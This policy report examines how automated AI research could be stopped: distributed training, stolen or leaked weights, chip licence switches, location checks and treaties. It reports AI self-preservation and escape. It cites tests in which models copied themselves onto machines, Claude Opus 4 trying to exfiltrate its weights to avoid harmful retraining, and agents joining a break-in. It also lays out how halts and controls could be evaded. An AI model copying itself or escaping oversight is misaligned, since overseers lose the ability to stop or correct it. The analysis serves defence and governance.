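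Parts of this already exist. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft, which has gone furthest in public, is connecting its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, also roughly 1,000 km apart, through a dedicated network intended for training across regions. Epoch currently projects that the two sites will have about 2.9 gigawatts of IT power in 2028, more than any single site it tracks.

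Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus where they can get the power, because linking sites takes harder engineering and more permits. It expects them to split a training run across sites mainly when the run needs more than 10 gigawatts.

The company that runs such a network can stop it by cancelling the jobs, as it would at a single site. Outsiders who control only one site would find it harder to stop the work. If a court in Georgia closed the Atlanta campus during an ordinary training run, the whole run would stall because the other site would need Atlanta's gradients to continue. But Microsoft could restart from a checkpoint in Wisconsin, where the Georgia court has no authority. If an ordinary run were spread over 23 sites, closing any one of them would interrupt the run but not end it. A federal order to the company would cover all the sites.

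Newer methods would let a training run continue without interruption when some of its chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the chips into independent groups, which send their updates to a central program called the synchroniser. The synchroniser can proceed once it has received an update from just one of eight groups. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, where one failed about every 26 seconds, the system kept 88% of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for the best ordinary method. The system was designed to withstand breakdowns, but it would also protect a run against someone deliberately shutting down a site.

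*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method on real machines, training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This model is far smaller than the leading ones, and the newsletter Data Center Richness expects the method to supplement the largest clusters, not replace them.

Stopping the synchroniser would not be enough to halt such a run. Each group trains without waiting for the synchroniser, and relies on it for the signal that the run is over. Without it, the groups would keep training their separate copies until someone cancelled those jobs too.

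### Training pooled over the internet

Training runs that pool chips from many owners remain small. The table compares four of them with Grok 4's training run, which used about 5×10^26 operations. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of training data.

| Run | Organiser | Weights | Operations | Grok 4 used |
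|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 2.9×10^23 | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | 1,050 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 3.1×10^22 | 16,000 times as much |

Leading developers have probably trained models with more computing power since Grok 4, so the real gap is likely wider. Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on several other tests.

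Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Staying on the 20-fold trend after Covenant-72B would require completing a pooled run of about 10^25 operations by March 2027.

For networks that pool computers from many owners, finding enough chips is a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have supplied about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin miners, who work for money, have built equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site. Epoch therefore thinks pooled networks could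 grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. They still limit what governments can regulate through large data centres, because a model small enough for a pooled network can avoid those data centres.

### Who can halt a pooled run

Anyone with a suitable graphics card and a fast enough connection could help train Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large group of them disconnected at the same time about two-thirds of the way through. The model's error rose briefly, then recovered without anyone intervening.

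Pluralis could still have ended the run by itself. The software split the model's layers into seven consecutive parts, and volunteers could work only on the middle five. The company ran the first and last parts on its own machines, which also did all the averaging. Its admission service gave each new machine a short-lived digital pass, and the company could expel a machine by not renewing its pass. No volunteer held the whole model, so the volunteers could not have carried on without Pluralis.

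The Covenant-72B run would be harder to keep stopped. A program called a validator tests the participants' updates and chooses which to include. The participants exchange updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and earn rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. Either the validator's operator or Cloudflare could interrupt the run immediately. If the rewards lost their value, many participants would probably leave. A code host such as GitHub could remove the software, but participants would still have their copies.

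Training could restart after any of these measures. Every participant in Covenant-72B has the complete model, and the organisers have published saved versions for anyone to download. A few participants could set up another validator, rent storage elsewhere and continue. They would still need a way to pay for the computing, which may be the hardest part to replace.

Removing participants is much less effective than removing a coordinator. Suppose a run like Covenant-72B has 20 equal participants and 60 days left, and progresses in proportion to the number of participants. If nobody replaces those who leave, the remaining time is as follows.

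| Share removed | Participants left | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 60 |
| 15% | 17 | 71 |
| 50% | 10 | 120 |
| 90% | 2 | 600 |

Removing half the network delays the organisers by two months. Removing 90% makes the run hopelessly slow, but two participants could keep it going while they looked for others. In real networks, new participants also replace lost ones. Nearly all requests to join Pluralis-8B were rejected, mostly because the run was full, and a newcomer's work counted fully after only about eight hours of catching up.

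A model split into parts is more vulnerable to the targeted removal of machines. Suppose 60 volunteer machines were divided equally among five parts of a model, with no company machines as backup. If police seized 30 machines at random, the chance that at least one part would lose all 12 of its machines is only about 0.03%, so training would almost certainly continue. If they seized the 12 machines that held one part, training would stop at once, even with the other 48 still running. Pluralis guarded against this by keeping four of its own machines on each middle part.

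Machines that stay connected but work badly can do more damage than machines that disconnect. In Avraham and colleagues' tests on models with about a billion weights, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging. It recovered fully once the system dropped the failing machines.

### AI researchers that share only results

Of the workloads described earlier, only the largest training runs benefit strongly from a giant campus or a private fibre network. Inference, small experiments and much of reinforcement learning can easily be spread over many sites. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines around the internet to generate attempts at problems, while other machines used those attempts to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. Slow connections matter little for this work because the attempts can come from a version of the model that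 is a few training steps out of date.

The 20 participants in Covenant-72B, with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, had about 360 H100-equivalents between them. Under the earlier assumptions, those chips could run about 1,800 AI researchers, with nothing left over for experiments. The researchers could share a finding in a few kilobytes of text, but they could not test an idea that needed a training run too large for any single machine.

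Research spread over many sites is easiest to halt when all the AI researchers use the same company's model over the internet. The company can cut them all off at once, as Anthropic did to its customers when it withdrew Fable 5. If each machine has its own copy of the weights, someone has to stop every machine separately. Closing the website where the AI researchers exchange results would slow them down, but they could find another, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board in July.

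## Stolen, leaked or self-copied models

A developer can cut off everyone who uses its model over the internet, but it can't cut off a copy of the weights running on someone else's chips. Whoever administers those machines decides what the copy does, and anyone else who wants to stop it has to find them first.

### Four ways weights get out

A foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights by hacking the developer or recruiting one of its employees. It would probably run the model in a data centre in its own country, where the police and the power company answer to the same government. Satellites cannot show which model a data centre is running, so other countries would most likely learn of the theft from spies, defectors or traces left at the developer.

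Criminals might want a model for fraud, extortion or resale. Few gangs own a data centre, so most would have to rent chips under false names or break into other people's machines. Both leave evidence, because cloud providers keep payment records and victims can trace attacks.

A leak has the same effect as deliberately publishing a model's weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing copies. Someone willing to wait may not need to steal a model, because a comparable one may soon be openly published. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that openly published models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

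A misaligned model could also copy its own weights to machines outside its developer's control. It would then run itself, perhaps with help from people it had paid or deceived.

| Route | Who runs the copy | Who could find it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a state | Its intelligence service, or a company it trusts | Other states' spies | The thief's own government |
| Theft by criminals | The gang or its customers | Cloud providers, victims, police | Cloud providers, police |
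| Open publication | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody could find every copy | The owner of each machine |
| Self-copying | The model, perhaps with human helpers | Cloud providers, network operators, owners of hacked machines | Cloud providers, police, owners of hacked machines |

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, without using its weights. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The competitor gets an imitation of the original model, and the developer can interrupt the process by closing accounts.

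A model can also escape its developer's control by running on the developer's own chips without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of such "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because the developer owns the machines, it can still shut down such a copy after finding it.

### What it takes to run a copy

The memory that a model's weights need depends on how many there are and how precisely the chips store each one:

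memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At 8 bits each, 5 trillion weights fill 5,000 gigabytes. The data the model stores while running might add another fifth, for a total of 6,000 gigabytes, which would fill 75 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Rented servers usually hold eight chips, so a thief would need ten. Rounding each weight to 4 bits halves the memory needed for the weights but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

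The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 an hour for each H100 and five AI researchers per chip. The number of AI researchers could again be ten times lower or higher.

| Weights | Bits per weight | Memory (GB) | H100s | Rent per year | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 8 | 6,000 | 80 | $1.4 million | 400 |
| 5 trillion | 4 | 3,000 | 40 | $700,000 | 200 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,200 | 16 | $280,000 | 80 |
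| 1 trillion | 4 | 600 | 8 | $140,000 | 40 |

A successful criminal gang could afford any of these. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024. The 2,000 H100s needed for 10,000 AI researchers would cost about $35 million a year to rent, so only the richest gangs could afford them. Hacked machines would be free, but a large model needs servers with fast links between them. Most such servers are in data centres whose owners would notice if 80 expensive chips were suddenly busy.

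### Running copies is not frontier research

All the chips in the table are running the model, which leaves none for experiments or training. If the holder of 2,000 H100s stopped running its AI researchers and used every chip for training, repeating Grok 4's training run would take about 20 years. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s and $700 million in rent. A criminal could not easily hide a rental of that size.

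A state could repeat the run. Huawei's Horinger campus could spare about 71,000 H100-equivalents from running AI researchers. If they worked as efficiently as assumed for New Carlisle, they would finish the run in about seven months, but none would be free for experiments during that time.

A stolen model also comes without most of its developer's research knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike weights, this knowledge is seldom in one file. It is spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. The thief would have to rediscover much of it or steal it separately. Some of it may be easy to steal, since RAND notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give an idea away.

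The holder of a copy can still make progress without large training runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) improved the software around one model, such as its instructions and tools, and the model then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same score on a set of hacking tasks. Automated researchers running on a few dozen chips could look for similar improvements. How far they would get depends on whether better software can drive progress by itself, which is unresolved.

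### How well developers guard the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and at level 2 also professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds protection against organised criminals and disloyal employees. At level 4 the developer can resist most state hacking, and at level 5 it can resist the most capable states even when its weights are their top priority. The report covers 38 distinct lines of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

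Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to place them on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter security measures for Claude Opus 4. It designed them to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which is roughly level 3. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 0.01 gigabits per second, copying a 5,000-gigabyte file would take 46 days.

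A limit like that helps only if the weights stay behind it. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though the speaker expected developers to increasingly keep them inside data centres.

Level 5 is still mostly a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what a data centre would need to reach it, had its first revision only in 2026. Hackers working for a state look for the same kinds of weakness that OpenAI's own agents used in their July break-in and that Anthropic found in its systems, where it counted thousands of security issues. Neither case is evidence that anyone took weights.

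### Whether a model can copy itself

AISI has tested the separate skills that a model would need to copy itself, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing capacity. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded at these tasks less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were better at getting money and computing capacity than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

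The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion in February, saying that a loss of control would require many abilities to work together over long periods, which was "beyond current systems". The attack on Hugging Face in July weakened that judgement, although OpenAI could still shut its agents down because they ran on machines it controlled.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade published the first demonstration of a model independently breaking into a machine and installing a working copy there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that Anthropic's models succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% a year earlier, and OpenAI's in 33%, up from none. Palisade had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable. The copied file was about 119 gigabytes. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so Claude must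 have been installing some other model. The result therefore shows that Claude can install a model on a vulnerable machine, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small models will be able to spread without a data centre within months. To test the hardware, they split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and the model ran, though slowly.

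In a separate test, the researchers put a self-copying AI program on one of eight simulated devices. With GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from Z.AI, the program reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, these models' success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

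Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, dismissed the conclusion. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to doubt that the program would spread as easily through real homes. The objections matter less for the trend, because the small models failed under the same easy conditions and are catching up.

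Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, a program that began on 15 boxes would reach a million in about seven weeks. That is slow for a computer worm and would give defenders time to act. But the owners of a million cheap devices are unlikely to check them, and no company could switch off all the copies. This is a threat from small models, though, and a million television boxes would be very poorly suited to developing a frontier model.

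Both Palisade and Anthropic told the models to spread, so their results show ability but not whether a model would try without that instruction. Some older evidence on this comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. The system card described rare cases in which the model tried to copy its weights to an outside server, in contrived scenarios where it expected to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes.

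### Who could stop a copy

A cloud provider can stop a copy by closing the account and shutting down the machines, if it can tell the thief from its other customers. A thief could rent from several providers, which would then have to act together.

Police can seize servers and arrest the people who pay for them, but usually only in their own country, and the effect may not last. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a network of hacked computers that criminals rented out. That April, they had the malicious software delete itself from victims' machines, but Emotet was back by November. A self-copying model with no central servers would be harder to take over this way.

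If a state stole the model, the only party that could easily stop it is the government that wanted it. Other governments could threaten sanctions or appeal to the thief's own fear of a misaligned model, but they would first have to prove who had it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, where participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, one of the main needs was to establish who was behind the attack.

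Network operators can block traffic to and from machines they have identified as running the copy, which isolates it but leaves it running. At a state-owned site, the network operator probably answers to the same state.

The original developer can do little directly. It has no account on the machines running the copy, and cancelling its own passwords does not affect weights that have already been copied. It cannot correct the copy's faults, because a software update reaches only the machines that accept it. Breaking into the thief's computers to delete the weights would generally be a crime under American law, even though the weights are stolen. The developer can mainly help by sharing what it knows about the model's weaknesses and typical behaviour, and by helping investigators recognise the model's work.

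### Last resorts against a model that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and quickly if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

| Measure | What it would damage | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
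| Nuclear explosions in space, to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Power grids, communications and computers on the ground | Buildings protect the machines inside them, and other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Finance, emergency services, traffic control and industry | The network has no central switch, and the AI might find other routes |
| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up computing capacity | Other users' computers | The AI might adapt faster, and the programs might be hard to remove |
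| A "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the copies | Little, if people keep control of it | The limits that keep it safe might also make it too weak |

Disabling computers with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would take more weapons than supporters of the idea might expect. An explosion low enough to produce the strongest pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres are built much like that. Vermeer also points out that people might need the wrecked computers and power grids to fight whatever survived.

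The most practical way to disrupt the internet might be through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. But other computers store copies of the addresses, so most names would keep working for about a day, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Any of these measures would at best keep the AI from spreading. People would still have to remove the existing copies of the AI, and organise that work without the internet.

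Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising but highly speculative, and concludes that governments should focus on prevention and agree on a joint response in advance. The study's scenario is deliberately extreme, with an AI that can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a large scale. Stopping a clumsy model on a few thousand hacked machines would not require considering nuclear weapons, and would be more like the operation against Emotet.

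### Would an illicit copy be outmatched?

Some people expect an escaped or stolen model to be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, because it would have so little hardware. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too many resources for self-replication to be feasible at present. Vermeer makes a similar argument in favour of the hunter AI, which could use whole data centres while the rogue copy would have to find chips on scattered devices.

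New Carlisle alone has about 400 times the capacity of 2,000 H100s. This hardware gap would widen, because the leading sites keep growing and a copy in hiding can't expand much without attracting attention. A gang or an escaped model would therefore be very unlikely to overtake the model's developer in research, unless software alone were enough.

None of this applies to theft by a state with its own campuses. Horinger has about a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity, and its owner would not have to hide from the local police. An escaped model also might not stay short of money. Running 400 AI researchers would cost $1.4 million a year, which they could cover if each earned $10 a day, and getting money was among the tasks that models did best in AISI's tests. Identity checks and frozen accounts would make this harder, but human accomplices could help with both.

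A weaker copy can also do serious harm without winning a research race. An attacker needs to find only one hospital or power company with poor security, while defenders have to protect them all. More computing capacity helps defenders find and repair weaknesses faster, but only on systems whose owners give them access and install the repairs.

The argument also depends on the developer's own systems helping. If a model copied itself because it was misaligned, the copies still working for the developer have the same weights and may well have the same goals. In July some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but about 700 took part. A developer might do better to hunt the escaped copy with an older model or another company's, though using a weaker model would lose part of the advantage that was supposed to make the copy harmless.

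## Chip switches, treaties and sabotage: stopping research worldwide

A state that halts automated AI research on its territory does not stop it elsewhere. Companies may move the work abroad, or competitors in other countries may overtake them. Bitcoin mining moved within months of China's 2021 ban. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the American share of the world's mining rose from about 17% in April that year to 35% in August. AI research would need bigger buildings, but its weights and code could cross a border in a day. Competitors may not need that code or those weights, since openly published models are not far behind the leading closed ones.

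Proposals for stopping the research worldwide include switches built into AI chips, a treaty, and the threat of sabotage. Chip switches require chipmakers to cooperate, and a treaty requires governments to. Sabotage is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone's cooperation.

### How a chip could require a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed using secure circuits on AI chips to enforce rules such as export controls. The report, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but that these needed hardening against attackers who could take a chip apart.

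One such mechanism is an expiring licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. When that runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how this could work in future chips:

1. A small security circuit on the chip generates a long random number.
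2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority that issues licences, perhaps a regulator.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signature is the licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the factory built into it. An old licence fails because it belongs to a different number.
5. The circuit adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then deducts one unit for every operation it permits.
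6. At zero, the circuit blocks something the chip cannot work without, such as the routing of data.

The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. To halt it, the authority only has to stop issuing licences.

That could take days. Petrie suggests licences that last long enough to outlive a network failure. If they last a week and chips renew them on different days, refusing renewals would stop about a seventh of the chips each day. A model could copy its weights elsewhere within hours. Turning off the racks would be much faster. A chip's allowance resets to zero whenever it loses power, so even if a model had taken over the building's software and switched the power back on, the chips would not run without a new licence.

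A thief could try to cut the security circuit out or defeat it with a jolt of voltage. Petrie would therefore put thousands of these circuits on each chip, next to the parts that do the computing, so that a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging anything else. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

The design is meant to stop a secret, well-funded project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a state that openly attacks the chips is a more ambitious goal. Even if the design meets the 10,000-chip target, a secret project might still unlock 2,000 H100s, which could run 10,000 AI researchers under the earlier assumptions.

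### Chips already sold

Nobody can add new circuits to a finished chip. An earlier design, from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would deliver a simpler licence check by updating the firmware, the software built into a chip. Existing chips with a few common security features might support it within a year. But an owner who expected a halt could refuse the update, and a firmware check gives a skilled attacker a single point to defeat.

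New hardware would take longer. Major changes to a chip's design typically need two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If every AI chip sold from 2029 had a switch and the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would still provide about 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Those chips would include everything sold between now and 2029, so there would probably be far more unlicensed capacity than exists today.

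Chipmakers would also need a reason to include the switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents licensing as a pause button for governments or international bodies, expects this to take regulation or a treaty. Huawei would put a switch in its chips only if the Chinese government wanted one.

### Location checks and the American bills

The US Congress is close to requiring something weaker, a way to tell where a chip is. In the most common proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

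greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Johor Bahru within 4 milliseconds is therefore at most 400 km away by cable. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up. A delay makes the chip look farther away, which is a warning sign, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

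A smuggler could cheat by extracting a chip's key and having another device near the server answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead. In small tests, they identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes timed messages backed by physical inspections as the best available system, but argues that people have paid too little attention to its weaknesses. It estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip or for what, so it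 would not detect a misaligned model running in Indiana.

Nvidia has started to use such checks. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company said it would require chip-rental companies outside the United States to run its location software, but gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with the roughly 400,000 that Stargate Abilene alone would have if all its chips were GB200s.

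The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose timed messages, periodic audits or another method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a periodic audit by moving chips elsewhere, and argues that inspections should come without warning.

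The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measure has a good chance, but it is not yet law.

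The Chip Security Act would do little to halt research directly, because it applies to chips abroad and most of the known capacity is in the United States. It also would not require an off switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch". The group calls this a ban on kill switches, but the quoted words only make them optional. Location records could still help inspectors find chips, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, noted in 2024 that regulators could one day combine location checks with a remote lock.

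### Who would hold the key

A licensing authority could stop far more than research, because the same chips may serve hospitals and banks and the licence does not depend on what a chip is computing. An attacker, possibly a misaligned AI, could license any number of chips by stealing the signing key, or permanently disable all of them by destroying every copy of it.

Petrie recommends backups of the key in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign each licence. The number of signatures also determines who can halt the chips:

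refusals needed to halt = parties − signatures required + 1.

If chips need signatures from three of five governments to run, any three governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign. One refusal is enough if all five must sign, while all five must refuse if only one signature is required. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a thief to run chips and easier to halt a dangerous model, but also makes it easier for one government to shut down a competitor's economy.

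Few states would accept a switch that only the US government controlled, especially after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Chinese officials had already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls, and Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches and backdoors. According to Transformer, even location tracking could push foreign buyers towards Huawei. The switch would then cover fewer chips, mostly in countries already friendly with the United States. Shared control would reduce that problem, but governments would first have to agree on the rules.

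### "Off Switch and Halt"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed case for such an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and favours "Off Switch and Halt". The Off Switch is the equipment, laws and institutions that countries would need to stop dangerous AI work on demand. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades.

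Governments could build the Off Switch without agreeing that they will ever need the Halt. That makes it easier to support for people who doubt MIRI's view that continuing AI development would probably lead to extinction. Barnett and Scher concede that their plan would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would not by itself solve the problem. They also see a moderate risk that it would lock in bad rules or rulers, since a body that can stop AI everywhere has a lot of power.

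In November 2025, MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would register AI chips, track new ones from the factory to a registered site, and move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored site. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for cheating.

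These limits are strict. Grok 4's training used 500 times the permitted maximum of 10^24 operations, though the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B would have stayed under it. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside a monitored site, would need about five years to reach the maximum, but it could run about 80 AI researchers. The five-year figure assumes each chip runs at a fifth of its on-paper speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

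Barnett and colleagues have considered a more drastic measure, ending chip production, which would be easier to check. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But by the earlier estimate, a site without replacements might still have two-thirds of its chips after five years, so the treaty would have to control existing chips too.

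### Verification and trust

Inspectors would have to find the chips, and sales records would not be enough. Restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and companies in Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. A hidden cluster of 2,000 H100s, drawing about three megawatts, could carry out a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. The same cluster would need 20 years to repeat Grok 4's training. A treaty could therefore prevent a secret giant project much more reliably than a secret small one. How much this difference matters depends again on whether software alone can drive progress.

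Even when inspectors know where chips are, they need a way to check what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights during training, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and compare the results. This could expose a false description of a training run. It would help less in detecting automated AI research, because a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is writing code for a customer or for its own successor. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to read the model's work, and companies and armies would object.

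The limits would also need regular revision, because as methods improve, a cap that is safe one year could be too high a few years later. MIRI's draft bans some research for this reason, but a research ban is much harder to verify than a ban on large data centers.

Past arms control gives reasons for both hope and doubt. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other destroy missiles under a 1987 treaty, although neither side trusted the other. But the Soviet Union also joined the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran the largest such programme in history. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could delay inspectors at an undeclared site for up to 24 days. Uranium leaves traces after such a delay, but a company could use the time to remove all its servers.

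Even honest members might worry about another member quitting, because the monitored chips would still be on that state's soil. By the earlier estimates, New Carlisle could repeat Grok 4's training in about 24 days, while Horinger would need about seven months, so China would have more to fear from a sudden American withdrawal than the United States would from a Chinese one. Chips that needed licences from both countries would reduce this risk in a way that equal limits on paper would not, because each country could refuse to license the other's chips.

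### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

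US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that in a written statement, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Neither side has publicly agreed to register chips, admit inspectors or limit training runs. The incident channel could still shorten the delivery step of the stopping time if a model escaped from one country into the other. But the government with the problem would first have to learn of the escape from a company and then choose to report it.

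### Deterrence by sabotage

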